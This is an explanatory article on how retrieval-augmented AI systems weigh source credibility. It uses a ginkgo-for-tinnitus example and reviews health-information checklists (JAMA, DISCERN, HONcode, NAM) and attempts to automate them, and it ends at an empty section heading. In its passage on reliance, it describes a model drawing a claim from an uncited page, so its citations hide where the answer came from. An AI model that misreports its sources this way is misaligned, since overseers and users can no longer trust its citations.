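# Teaching retrieval-augmented models to judge the credibility of the sources they cite

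## What does a retrieval-augmented model do with its sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents and a language model reads them to write an answer, usually with citations. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, which has gaps and stops at a certain date. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model also cannot name the passage that supports its answer, even when the answer is right. Google now uses RAG for the AI Overviews in its search results, and other companies sell access to web search tools that let a model do much the same.

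A document's source is the person, organisation or site it comes from. Ordinary search software selects documents by how closely they match the question, but a close match is little evidence that a document is credible.

### One question, three pages

Suppose someone with tinnitus (hearing a sound, such as ringing, that has no outside source) asks an assistant whether ginkgo helps. *Ginkgo biloba* extract is the herbal supplement people most often take for tinnitus, according to *S3 Guideline*, the treatment guideline of the German ear, nose and throat society (DGHNO-KHC). The search step finds three pages and scores how closely each one matches the question. The pages and scores are invented for this example.

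| Page | What a visitor finds there | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement seller | The company promises that ginkgo relieves tinnitus by improving blood flow to the ear, and sells the capsules | 0.90 |
| Forum thread | One poster's ringing faded after a month on ginkgo; another took it for half a year, noticed nothing, and heard from a doctor that trials had not shown a benefit | 0.80 |
| National health service | General advice on tinnitus, with two sentences on ginkgo: trials have not shown that it works better than placebo, and people on blood thinners should be careful | 0.75 |

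The standard for judging the pages in this example is a review by Cochrane, an international organisation that pools the results of medical trials. *Ginkgo biloba herbal supplement for tinnitus*, based on a search for trials up to June 2022, concluded that ginkgo may have little or no effect compared with placebo and that the evidence is very uncertain. The seller is therefore wrong to promise relief, but a page claiming that science had proved ginkgo useless would also overstate the evidence.

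### From the index to the citation

Credibility is how much a source or document deserves to be believed, judged before anyone checks its claims. It can affect an answer at four points: the choice of sites to index, the ranking of results, the weight the model gives to what it reads, and the choice of pages to cite.

**Indexing.** Before anyone asks about ginkgo, the system's builders assemble an index, the stored collection that every search runs over. Software splits each document into chunks, passages short enough to search and read. Tang and colleagues note that a crude split can cut a page in the middle of a thought. It can presumably also separate a health claim from the price list or the author's name further down the page, both of which a careful reader would look for.

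When builders choose what to put in the index, they in effect judge credibility once for all future questions. They can restrict the index to texts they have vetted or open it to the web. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. A curated collection holds sources the service can trust but leaves many questions uncovered, while the open web has material of very uneven quality on almost every question. Google's AI features draw on the open web. A page qualifies if it is in Google's search index, is eligible to appear there with a snippet, and belongs to a site that is included in those features, conditions that a supplement seller and a hospital can both meet.

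Developers who rent a search tool can filter sources with a domain list, which is a less precise method. OpenAI lets them name up to 100 sites to allow or 100 to block. The sample code in its documentation, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. In the ginkgo example, that list would remove the seller and the forum, but also the national health service unless a developer added it.

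The system may rewrite the question before searching. Google's models generate a set of related queries and run them together, which the company calls query fan-out. In another technique, HyDE, a model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches with that draft, on the theory that documents look more like answers than like questions. Tang and colleagues warn that the retriever will match the generated text whether or not anything in the collection supports it. If the draft mentioned better circulation in the inner ear, the seller's page would match it very well.

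Retrieval then gives each passage a score. Sparse retrieval looks for the question's exact words. Dense retrieval uses a model to turn the question and the passage into vectors, long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. The score is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. If both vectors have length one, the score is at most 1 and gets closer to 1 as their directions align. Many systems run both methods and merge the rankings. A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder the best candidates more carefully.

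Suppose the three scores in the table come from a dense retriever. Sorting by relevance puts the seller first at 0.90, the forum second at 0.80 and the health service last at 0.75. This order makes sense because the seller's page is entirely about ginkgo for tinnitus, whereas the health service gives the subject two sentences in a passage on all kinds of treatments. But if the system passes only the top two passages to the model, the only page with a sound answer is left out. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) observe in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that standard RAG systems rank by similarity of meaning alone and ignore where a document comes from. A system that multiplied each score by a weight for the source could reverse the order.

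**Reading.** The surviving passages go into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it writes. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put the procedure in one line:

y = LM([x, D])

Here x is the user's question, D the set of retrieved documents, LM the language model and y its answer; the square brackets join the question and documents into one text. The formula doesn't distinguish good documents from bad ones. The proposed alternative pairs every document d with a credibility label c, so the model receives the question followed by pairs [c, d]. Whether a model uses the label depends on its training.

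Without such labels, the model has only the passages and a few facts about them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives typical advice, recommending that each passage be bundled with its source, web address and date. In *Web search tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the search function of its Claude models, a result consists of the address, the title, the date of the last update and the content. There is no separate field for an author, a medical reviewer or a funder. If the passage doesn't include these details, the domain name may be the best clue the model has.

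If all three ginkgo pages reach the model, it has to reconcile a promise, a forum where opinion is split, and a sceptical paragraph. It might follow the view that most of the text favours, the passage that came first, or the page with the official-looking address. It might also blend them and write that some people find ginkgo helpful although evidence is limited. Each of these is a way of weighing sources, and the answer alone may not show which one the model used.

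**Citing.** The last step attaches pages to sentences. Google's interface for developers returns each citation with its start and end position in the answer, so a program can match each link to its text. Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of the cited passage. The citations are still an incomplete record of what the model read. For example, a model could take the theory about blood flow from the seller and cite only the health service. OpenAI notes that models often consult more pages than they cite, and it offers developers the full list on request.

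Many current systems repeat this sequence several times. In what researchers call agentic RAG, the model controls the search, choosing whether to search, what to look for and when to stop. A reasoning model using OpenAI's tool can run a search, open a page and look for a phrase inside it. The model can therefore act on credibility during the search, for example by adding "Cochrane" to its query or leaving the seller's link unopened. It can also skip the search. Anthropic describes Claude as answering directly when a question concerns established facts, in which case there are no retrieved sources to judge. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool let Claude write code that filters results before they enter the prompt, again with relevance as the stated aim. The model mostly doesn't control the index. In the systems that Tang and colleagues examined, people assembled the collection beforehand and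 the agent could not change it.

### Five properties that come apart

*Relevance* is how closely a document matches the question, whatever its quality. The seller's page is highly relevant. The TREC (2021) guidelines for grading health pages deliberately keep relevance separate from quality. TREC is a long-running series of search engine evaluations under NIST, the US standards agency. Assessors had to call a page useful if a searcher would find it useful, even when the assessors believed it was wrong or dangerous, because people often do not recognise misinformation.

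*Credibility*, unlike relevance, is judged from evidence about the document and its origin. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, call each small piece of such evidence a credibility signal. A signal may be a feature of the text, a fact about the text such as its date, or a fact about its publisher. Credibility can be judged for a single document or a whole source, and the two judgements can differ, since a good hospital can publish a careless page. TREC told its assessors to look for a qualified author, references and a reputable publisher, and to distrust marketing and personal advice on forums. By that standard, the health service's page ranks first and the other two rank well below it, almost the reverse of the relevance ranking.

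*Correctness* is whether a document's claim agrees with the best available evidence. The second forum poster, who passed on what a doctor had said about the trials, is close to correct but has almost no credibility. Srba and colleagues make the general point that content lacking credibility need not be false. It is more awkward when a credible source is incorrect. *Ginkgo biloba extract in the treatment of tinnitus* (2011), a PubMed-listed systematic review of placebo-controlled trials, reports evidence that one standardised ginkgo extract works. Cochrane's later review does not support that finding, but a domain list that admits PubMed also admits the 2011 article.

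In practice, people find it hard to judge credibility separately from correctness. TREC's guidelines treat a claim that contradicts well-known medical consensus as a mark of low credibility, so credibility judgments depend partly on correctness. This is reasonable advice for a human assessor, but it helps a machine less, because a system that could already recognise every claim contrary to the evidence would have little need to assess the source's credibility.

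A cited document *supports* a claim if it states or implies that claim. A supported claim can still be wrong, as when the assistant writes that ginkgo relieves tinnitus and cites the seller. If the assistant writes that trials have shown no clear benefit but cites the seller by mistake, the claim is correct but unsupported. A check that compares sentences with cited pages catches the mistaken citation but not the false claim. Einarsson and colleagues point out that even a system that cites flawlessly has to draw on trustworthy sources.

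A model *relies* on a document if removing or changing the document would change the answer. Suppose the model learned in training that ginkgo has no proven benefit, writes that, and cites the health service page. The page supports the sentence but may have contributed nothing to it. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that accurate citations cannot establish that the cited passage produced the answer. They point to a test that removes the retrieved evidence, or replaces it with evidence that contradicts it, and checks whether the answer changes. A model can also rely on a document without citing it, as with the blood-flow theory taken from the seller. This case is more worrying for an overseer, meaning anyone who checks the system from inside or outside the company, because the citations don't reveal it.

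### Why health is the test case

Published checklists for rating the quality of health information have long existed, and many health questions have answers based on pooled trials. Researchers can therefore test whether pages that look credible are also correct, which is much harder with political commentary or restaurant reviews. Errors about health can also do more harm. DGHNO-KHC warns that ginkgo can interact with blood thinners and cause severe bleeding, so a person who follows the seller's advice may be physically harmed. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, accounts for this in its scoring. It treats an incorrect health page as harmful, where ordinary search evaluation would count it as merely irrelevant, and scores documents from 12 down to −3. A very useful, correct page of excellent credibility gets 12, and a useless page gets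 0. A useful but incorrect page of excellent credibility gets −3, which is lower than the score for the same error on a disreputable site. The answer key simplifies by labelling every treatment either helpful or unhelpful, which would work badly for ginkgo as a tinnitus treatment because the evidence is very uncertain.

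## What do the established health criteria ask, and are pages that meet them correct?

*Evaluating the Quality of Health Information in a Changing Digital Ecosystem* (Keselman, Arnott Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes the first study of consumer health pages to appear in MEDLINE, the US index of medical journals. That study, published in 1997, reviewed 41 pages on managing a child's fever at home and found that only a few were complete and accurate. The best-known checklists for rating health information date from the same few years. Most of their items concern things visible on a page, such as a name, a date or a list of references, so readers without medical training can apply them.

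### The checklists

The JAMA benchmarks are the shortest. Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio proposed them in 1997 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. Tan, Ko and Fan (2023), in *The Readability and Quality of Web-Based Patient Information on Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma*, used them to rate websites about a rare cancer of the upper throat. In their version, a page earns one point for each of these:

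- *Authorship*: the authors' names, affiliations and credentials.
- *Attribution*: references and sources for the content, and copyright information.
- *Disclosure*: who owns the website, and any sponsorship, advertising or commercial funding.
- *Currency*: the dates of posting and updating.

Each page receives a total score from 0 to 4, although raters often check the rest of the site too. In *Analysis of online information available for treatment of depression*, Clarke and Ghezzi (2019) gave credit for anything they could reach within three clicks.

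DISCERN examines a text's content more closely. Britain's National Health Service and the British Library developed it in 1996 and 1997, originally for printed leaflets. An expert panel drew the criteria from a random sample of material on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome (Charnock, Shepperd and Needham, 1999, *DISCERN*). A rater answers 16 questions about one publication, each on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes).

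Questions 1 to 8 concern reliability: whether the text has clear aims, achieves them, is relevant, makes clear its sources and the age of its information, is balanced, points to further help, and mentions areas of uncertainty. Questions 9 to 15 concern treatment choices: how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what happens without treatment, the effect on quality of life, whether more than one option exists, and whether the text helps patient and doctor decide together. Question 16 is an overall rating. Total scores range from 16 to 80, and Tan and colleagues class 64 or more as excellent. Because the full form is long and takes some training, researchers also use Brief DISCERN, which has six questions.

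HONcode was a certificate for whole websites. Health On the Net, the foundation that ran it, launched the code in 1996. It had eight principles:

1. Authority: medical advice comes from qualified people, unless a notice makes clear that it does not.
2. Complementarity: the information supports the relationship between patient and doctor and does not replace it.
3. Confidentiality of visitors' personal data.
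4. Attribution of information to its sources.
5. Justifiability: evidence backs any claimed benefits.
6. Transparency, including a way to contact the site.
7. Financial disclosure.
8. An advertising policy that keeps advertisements distinct from other content.

Site owners applied voluntarily and for free, and a successful site could show the HONcode seal for a year before renewal. Health On the Net (2014) acknowledged that it relied "on the webmaster for honest representations" about compliance, although by then it was checking medical credentials against national registers and had introduced a logo that showed a site's current status.

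The foundation could not keep the scheme going, and *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued'* (Cherian, 2023) reproduces its notice that the service would end on December 15, 2022. In June 2023, Tan and colleagues still found the seal on one of the 57 websites they examined. A search system that treated the seal as a sign of credibility today would be relying on a check that nobody carries out.

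The most recent of these criteria apply to organisations. In 2021 the National Academy of Medicine (NAM), a US body of health experts, published *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media*, the work of an independent advisory group. YouTube sponsored the project, but its representatives attended only the first hour of the opening meeting, and the authors were not paid. The paper gives the authors' opinions and is not an official recommendation of the academy.

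Its principles are that a source should be science-based, objective, and transparent and accountable. Each principle has attributes, which are observable practices such as citing evidence or keeping lobbying separate from health information. A credible source should show most of the attributes, but the group refused to set a numerical threshold. Members of the public had asked for a simple rating system, and the group answered that the attributes do not all matter equally. The JAMA score, by contrast, gives a date the same weight as a list of references.

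Vetting thousands of organisations one by one would take too long, so the group proposed that a platform could start by presuming a source is credible if some outside mechanism already holds it to a standard. This covers accredited hospitals and universities, journals in MEDLINE, and government agencies, which answer to legislatures and are subject to freedom of information laws. The group warned that these mechanisms are imperfect substitutes for vetting. For instance, a hospital's accreditation concerns the care it provides and is weak evidence that its social media posts are credible.

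The 2021 paper covered only US government bodies and non-profit organisations. According to *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information on Digital Platforms*, from the National Academy of Medicine (NAM), the World Health Organization (WHO) then convened a panel to consider the principles from a global perspective, and in 2022 it published a meeting report encouraging their use worldwide. The panel also wanted further work to adapt them to international audiences. The Council of Medical Specialty Societies, with NAM and WHO, convened a second committee, which addressed this in *Identifying Credible Sources of Health Information in Social Media: Phase 2* (2023), again with support from Google and YouTube. The committee added a principle that sources should be inclusive and equitable, partly because it was concerned that the other three might exclude credible voices from smaller or less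 established groups.

The second committee also extended the scheme to companies, unaccredited non-profits and individuals. It reasoned that a company that publishes health information to attract customers has an explicit conflict of interest, but can reduce the concern by meeting the principles and not promoting its own product in health posts. Individuals were the hardest case. For example, if the chief medical officer of a hospital group posts advice from a personal account, it is unclear how much of the group's credibility should carry over.

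### A misleading page with full marks

The ginkgo seller from the earlier example can do very well on the JAMA benchmarks. The following example compares the seller's page with the national health service's page. The features of the seller's page are all invented except the 2011 review.

| Benchmark | Supplement seller | National health service |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | A pharmacist's name, degree and employer: 1 | No individual author: 0 |
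| Attribution | Six references, including the 2011 review that reported benefits from one ginkgo extract: 1 | No references: 0 |
| Disclosure | A footer with the company's name and a statement that it sells the capsules: 1 | A statement of public ownership and funding: 1 |
| Currency | Dates of posting and last update: 1 | Date of last review: 1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 |

Even if every detail in the seller's column were true, the promise of relief would still go beyond the evidence Cochrane found. The disclosure point is an especially odd mark of credibility, because the seller earns it by admitting to a financial interest, which is a reason to believe the page less.

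A page that only promotes its own capsules would do worse under DISCERN, with low scores for balance, uncertainty, risks and alternatives. But it could still get a 5 on question 9, which covers how the treatment works, because the rater judges whether the explanation is there, not whether ginkgo really improves blood flow to the ear. The page would clearly go against the second NAM committee's advice not to promote one's own product.

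In surveys of real pages, companies sometimes score higher on the benchmarks than hospitals. In *Pelvic vein embolization*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2020) scored 50 pages about a procedure that blocks off enlarged veins in the pelvis. The table compares these pages' average JAMA scores with those from the throat cancer survey.

| Publisher | Tan and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
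| Companies | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Charities and other non-profits | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Professional societies | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Hospitals (Tan) or healthcare providers (Lee) | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The company averages come from three websites in one survey and six pages in the other, so they are weak evidence. The low scores for hospitals and other providers are more consistent. In the throat cancer survey, none of the hospital or family doctors' websites earned the authorship point. Many institutions presumably publish patient information in their own name and see no need for a byline.

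Raters may also apply the benchmarks differently. All 57 websites in the throat cancer survey earned the disclosure point, but only 10 of the 50 pages on pelvic veins did. Lee and colleagues describe this benchmark as disclosure of conflicts of interest, while Tan and colleagues' definition begins with ownership, which is a much easier requirement to meet. If that explains the gap, a JAMA score of 3 in one study is not equivalent to a 3 in another.

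Clarke and Ghezzi compared the JAMA scores of web pages about depression with the treatments the pages mentioned. They searched Google for "how to cure depression", analysed 174 of the first 200 results, and counted how many of five treatments in the UK's national guidelines each page mentioned: antidepressants, psychotherapy, exercise and lifestyle, social support, and electroconvulsive therapy. Government pages had some of the lowest JAMA scores but the highest median treatment count. News pages had a respectable JAMA median of 3 but the lowest treatment count, and they focused disproportionately on ketamine and psychedelics. Health portals, large sites devoted to medical information, did well on both measures.

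### Do higher scores go with accuracy?

Whether pages that meet the criteria are judged correct depends largely on how a study defines accuracy. Studies usually count how many of a clinical guideline's statements a page includes, so a page loses marks for omissions even if every sentence on it is true. The alternative is to look for false statements.

Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002), in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites*, used the guideline method on 121 websites about five topics, from ankle sprains to emergency contraception. They recorded whether each site named its sources, gave a date, and indicated how strong each piece of evidence was. Only 28 sites covered more than two thirds of the relevant guideline statements, and 50 covered less than a third.

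The measure of association was Kendall's tau-b, which compares how often the two measures put each pair of sites in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders, adjusting for ties. A value of 1 means the orders match, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Sites with the credibility features tended to be more accurate, but the correlations were slight or at best moderate. One reason may be that 113 of the 121 sites identified a source, so that feature could do little to distinguish accurate sites from inaccurate ones.

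*Quality of web based information on treatment of depression* (Griffiths and Christensen, 2000) tested the JAMA benchmarks on 21 popular depression websites. The sites averaged 4.7 out of 43 points when rated against guidelines, and their JAMA scores did not correlate significantly with that rating or with either of the study's other two measures of content. With so few sites, a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.43 to reach statistical significance, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web* found no significant correlation between a site's credentials and its completeness, but it compared only 12 sites, so the same caution applies.

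DISCERN has done considerably better. In *Website Quality Indicators for Consumers*, Griffiths and Christensen (2005) had two health professionals rate 24 depression websites against guidelines, while two other professionals and three consumers with a history of depression rated the sites with DISCERN. The professionals' DISCERN scores correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80 and the consumers' at 0.62, which means they shared about 64% and 38% of their variation with the guideline scores. With 24 sites, the 95% confidence interval for the consumers' correlation is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.8.

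The individual questions help explain the result. Question 3, on relevance, correlated most strongly with the guideline score, at 0.88 for professionals and 0.68 for consumers. Raters had to understand the text to judge whether it answered what readers might ask and whether its recommendations were realistic. Question 5, on the age of the information, had the weakest correlations, at 0.37 and 0.18, neither of them statistically significant. Raters could answer it by finding a date. This makes it harder to automate the criteria usefully, because software can find dates much more easily than it can judge relevance.

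Zermatten and colleagues (2010), in *Quality of Web-based information on depression*, found that a site's Brief DISCERN score, HONcode seal and affiliation all correlated with the quality of its content. However, one of three earlier studies that Griffiths and Christensen reviewed had found no clear relationship between full DISCERN scores and scientific quality. Much of the favourable evidence comes from depression websites, so it may not carry over to other subjects.

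*Commonly cited website quality criteria are not effective* (2008) tested 15 quality criteria on 343 pages from breast cancer searches. Two clinicians read the pages and found 41 inaccurate statements on 18 of them (5.2%). None of the criteria reliably identified those 18 pages, alone or in combination, and neither did the domain extension. Pages that met more criteria were slightly less likely to contain errors, but the number of criteria met accounted for only 1.6% of the variation.

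Errors this rare are hard to find with any checklist. If 80% of the accurate pages met a criterion but only half of the inaccurate ones did, 65 accurate pages and 9 inaccurate ones among the 343 would fail it. About seven of every eight failures would therefore be false alarms, and the other 9 inaccurate pages would pass. Meeting the criterion would lower a page's chance of containing an error only from 5.2% to 3.3%, so pages that met it would still need checking.

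These results conflict less than they seem to, because a page can omit much of a guideline without saying anything false. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy, Credibility, and Readability of Statin-Related Websites*, the average accuracy score was 14.35 and the best was 23, yet no website contradicted any item on the accuracy checklist; the low scores came from omissions. Omissions matter a lot to a patient who reads only one page. A RAG system can fill a gap in one page with passages from another, but it may repeat a false sentence in its answer.

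### Which features carry information?

Some features have indicated accuracy better than the checklists that contain them. Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, examined 100 pages on treating fever in children. Three features were associated with greater accuracy: the HONcode logo, an organisation's domain, and a copyright notice. Having a named author or an author with medical credentials was not. Advertising and the lack of a date were not associated with inaccuracy.

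The copyright notice was probably a sign that the publisher took care over its website, since the notice itself doesn't make advice about fever more accurate. It stops being a useful sign once careless publishers add one too. The domain result is also uncertain, because domain extensions did not help identify errors in the later breast cancer study.

Signs that a site is run by an organisation with some editorial control seem more reliable. In Griffiths and Christensen's 2005 sample, sites with an editorial board averaged 7.7 out of 20 on the guideline score, compared with 2.2 for those without one. Sites that involved a health professional averaged 7.2, compared with 1.4 for the rest, and organisations' sites scored higher than individuals'. Sites run by organisations and sites with editorial boards also did better in their 2000 survey. Whether a site sold something made no significant difference.

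Google's PageRank, which measures how many other pages link to a site and how important those pages are, correlated with the guideline score at 0.59, almost as strongly as the consumers' DISCERN ratings did. This correlation may be inflated because the researchers chose three sites at each PageRank level from 0 to 7, and a sample with such a wide spread tends to produce a higher correlation than the top results of a search would.

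Accuracy also varied by type of publisher during the pandemic. *Quality of web-based information about the coronavirus disease 2019*, a review of studies from the first year, reports that inaccurate statements were more common from independent users and less common from government and healthcare sources. News outlets did poorly in one study and well in another.

A page's subject can be a better guide to its accuracy than anything about its publisher. In the breast cancer study, the odds that a page contained an inaccuracy were 15.6 times as high if it discussed complementary or alternative medicine. By that standard, a page about ginkgo deserves extra scrutiny whoever wrote it. But the subject is not evidence that a claim is false, since the health service's sceptical sentences are also about ginkgo.

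Readers don't necessarily look for the features that help identify correct information. *Health misinformation, digital health literacy, and attitudes toward science among university students* reports a survey of 407 students in which the most common criterion for judging health information was that it be up to date (49%). Only 32% named scientific evidence.

### Why an open page can still be wrong

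A transparent page can still be inaccurate, partly because transparency is easier to achieve. A publisher can add a name, a date and a statement of ownership in a few minutes, but getting the medicine right takes expertise and continuing work. To be accurate, the ginkgo seller would also have to give up the claim it uses to sell the capsules.

References are a slightly better signal because they give a reader something to check, but a rater who applies the JAMA benchmarks only records whether they are present. The second NAM committee worried about publishers that cite pseudoscience, choose only the studies that suit them, or keep old citations after newer work has superseded them. The seller's use of the 2011 review is an example. A program that verified the link and compared the sentence with the abstract would find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the seller does not cite the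 later Cochrane review.

Scientific language can mislead in the same way. Keselman and colleagues studied 25 pages that came up in a search for natural ways to reverse type 2 diabetes. Most promised or strongly implied a complete recovery, and many sold products. Most also gave some biological explanation, sometimes at a level well beyond an educated layperson. The researchers tried to rate the pages with DISCERN but found they could not apply it fairly to formats as different as newspaper articles and patient testimonials. They added categories of their own that are more relevant to why such pages mislead than a missing date is, including promises of quick results, attacks on the medical establishment, and emotional anecdotes.

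Defenders of the criteria can fairly reply that nobody promised they would measure accuracy. The University of Oxford, which publishes DISCERN online, states that DISCERN cannot assess the accuracy of the underlying evidence, because that would require checking other sources. A University of Pittsburgh lecture similarly states that the HONcode seal did not guarantee scientific accuracy. The 1997 article that introduced the JAMA benchmarks had "Let the reader and viewer beware" in its title. On this view, the criteria give people what they need to form a judgement. For example, someone who learns from a page's footer that the author's employer makes the capsules it promotes can give less weight to the page's promises about them.

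This argument defends the criteria well as an aid to readers, but not the total score, which shows only how many criteria a page met and not what the page disclosed. Researchers have encouraged the confusion by treating high totals as a sign of quality. Clarke and Ghezzi describe a JAMA score of 3 or more as good, even though they also point out that the score doesn't measure scientific validity. A model that read the disclosures would be using the benchmarks more as their authors intended than one that received only a total score of 4.

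The NAM group took a similar view of labels. It advised platforms against marking sources as credible or not credible, and instead suggested descriptions such as "Accredited Health Care Organization", with a link to an explanation. Readers would then know what kind of organization the information came from and could decide how much weight to give that.

### When the official source is wrong

A system that trusts public health agencies by default will usually do better than one that trusts all sources equally. But the NAM group, in the same paper that recommended presuming these agencies credible, gave examples of their failures. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were slow to acknowledge that the coronavirus spreads through the air. The CDC also removed three pieces of pandemic guidance from its website because they did not meet its own scientific standards, and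 the group noted allegations of undue political pressure on the agency's staff.

The JAMA benchmarks would be of little use in such cases, because an agency's name, its ownership and the date of a page look much the same whether or not the guidance is sound. The NAM principles are better in principle, since they require science-based sources to offer information consistent with the best evidence available at the time. But the shortcut for government agencies relies on their legal accountability and doesn't involve reading the guidance.

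Accountability also tends to be slow. Congress can demand documents and question officials under oath, and outsiders can request records, but much of this happens after the public has read the advice. The group conceded that an agency's openness depends on its current leaders, and that politics can bias or limit what it publishes. Official bodies can also disagree. US states issued different guidance on masks during the pandemic, so a rule to trust government sources would have supported more than one answer.

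The group recommended that platforms assess content as well as sources, with people overseeing the process, and repeat the checks regularly, for example twice a year. A source that no longer met the principles should visibly lose its mark of credibility. Twice a year is infrequent for a system that may repeat a page's error thousands of times a day. Removing an entire agency over one page could also discard the best available advice on other subjects, so it would make more sense to lower the weight of only the affected page or topic.

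One way to notice an error on an agency's page is to compare it with independent sources, such as pooled trials or other countries' health agencies, and look more closely where they disagree. This would help most when a single agency changed its position without new evidence. It would have helped less with airborne transmission, which WHO and the CDC were both late to acknowledge.

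## Can software apply the health criteria?

People cannot rate every health page in a search index, so a system that uses the health criteria needs software to do part of the work. Software can score each page against a checklist such as DISCERN, or people can vet organisations and have software approve everything the accepted ones publish. Researchers have repeatedly tested page scoring. Microsoft uses the second method in a product but has published much less about how well it works.

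### From a checklist item to a classifier

To automate a checklist item, researchers usually turn it into a classification task. People label each page in a sample as passing or failing the item. A program then learns which features of the text go with each label, and the researchers test it on labelled pages it has not seen.

*AutoDiscern* (Kinkead, Allam and Krauthammer, 2020) automated scoring with Brief DISCERN, the six-question version of the DISCERN form. Two master's students trained for two months and then scored 269 pages about treatments for breast cancer, arthritis and depression. The researchers counted a score of 3 to 5 as a pass and 1 or 2 as a fail. They dropped question 13, on quality of life, because the raters agreed too little to give a program consistent labels to learn from.

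They trained a separate neural network for each of the other five questions. Each network converts every sentence on the page into a list of numbers and weights each sentence by its relevance to the question, a technique called attention. It then combines the weighted sentences to calculate the probability that the page passes. This design suits questions that a single line, such as a "last reviewed" date, can settle.

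The main measure of success was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the software's passes that are correct, recall is the share of the pages deserving a pass that the software passes, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose 20 of 100 pages name their sources, and a program passes 25 pages, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.67. It labels 85 pages correctly, but a program that failed every page would still label 80 correctly. Kinkead and colleagues therefore calculated F1 separately for passes and fails and averaged the two. The program that failed every page would score only 0.44 on that measure.

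The best network averaged 0.75 over the five questions. The best results for single questions were 0.86 for naming sources, 0.82 for dates, 0.81 for risks, 0.72 for how treatments work and 0.66 for benefits.

A version that used a language model trained on biomedical text labelled 81% of pages correctly, compared with 94% for manual rating. Both figures slightly overstate accuracy. The 94% measures how often each student agreed with the average of both students' scores, which includes the student's own. On the question about benefits, the network was right 77% of the time, the same as a program that passed every page. When the researchers excluded the fifth of pages where the network was least confident, accuracy on the rest rose to 86%, but somebody would have to rate the excluded pages by hand.

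The attention weights give some idea of what the networks had learned. For the date question, the sentences with the most weight were mostly review dates, but they also included "All rights reserved", which doesn't date the page. For the risks question, they were often headings such as "Side effects". A network that relies on such headings would rate a page much the same whether the paragraph below was accurate or false.

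Other checklists require more judgement. HealthNewsReview, a website that assessed US health journalism, had experts decide whether a story explained costs, showed an understanding of the quality of the evidence and used independent sources. *Automatically Assessing Quality of Online Health Articles* (Afsana, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers trained on 1,720 of these articles, which reached accuracies between 84% and 90%, depending on the criterion. *Assessing the accuracy and explainability of using ChatGPT to evaluate the quality* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, a general language model, on health news. According to its preprint, *Assessing the accuracy and reasoning of using ChatGPT to evaluate the quality*, the model did well on costs, with an F1 of 0.824, but scored below 0.5 on benefits, conflicts of interest and quality of evidence, and did worse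 overall than trained classifiers. Noticing that a story mentions a price is presumably much easier than noticing that the reporter misunderstood a trial.

### HONcode, criterion by criterion

Bayani, Ayotte and Nikiema (2023), in *Automated Credibility Assessment of Web-Based Health Information*, at least partly automated checks for all eight HONcode principles. They used 538 pages from 43 websites, supplied by a company that identifies reliable health sites. For four of the principles, they labelled individual sentences on 200 pages and trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise the relevant ones. For the other four, which concern a whole website, a program searched each site for keywords, and the researchers judged whether it returned the right page.

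| Principle | What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An author's or reviewer's name and degree | F1 0.97 |
| Complementarity | Advice to consult a doctor or call emergency services | F1 0.90 |
| Attribution | The date of the last update | F1 0.99 |
| Justifiability | Scientific references | F1 0.97 |
| Confidentiality | A page on cookies and personal data | Accuracy 0.97 |
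| Transparency | A contact or support page | Accuracy 0.82 |
| Financial disclosure | A page on sponsors or funding | Accuracy 0.51 |
| Advertising policy | A page on the site's advertising policy | Accuracy 0.51 |

The scores are near-perfect largely because the criteria were defined narrowly. HONcode's justifiability principle requires evidence for any claimed benefits, but the software only checked for references. Bayani and colleagues did not test whether a page is balanced, because they held that balance requires alignment with current science and belongs with fact-checking. The ginkgo seller from the earlier example already has a pharmacist's name, a date and six references, so it could pass all four sentence-level tests by adding a line that tells customers to ask their doctor.

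The 0.51 for funding and advertising is harder to interpret because the researchers counted an error whenever the program found no relevant page, even if the site had none. Many well-known public and international organisations publish no such information, so the figure reflects both failed searches and missing disclosures. Bayani and colleagues warn that applying these two principles to public bodies could unfairly lower their scores. A keyword search also can't find a sponsor that the site doesn't disclose.

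The researchers went further than earlier work on complementarity by training a second model to distinguish sites that try to replace the reader's doctor from sites that only omit the usual advice to see one, because the first kind does more harm. Real examples of that kind were scarce, so they had GPT-4 write some. The model identified 72% of the harmful sentences and 90% of the properly supportive ones.

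All the pages came from sites that the company had verified, and the same 43 sites supplied both the training and the test sentences. Websites tend to repeat their standard wording ("Medically reviewed by...") on every page, which makes the task easier. When the researchers checked a sample of sentences from the 338 pages they had set aside, 88% of the labels were right. These tests did not include sites that imitate the look of reliable ones.

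### Language models as raters

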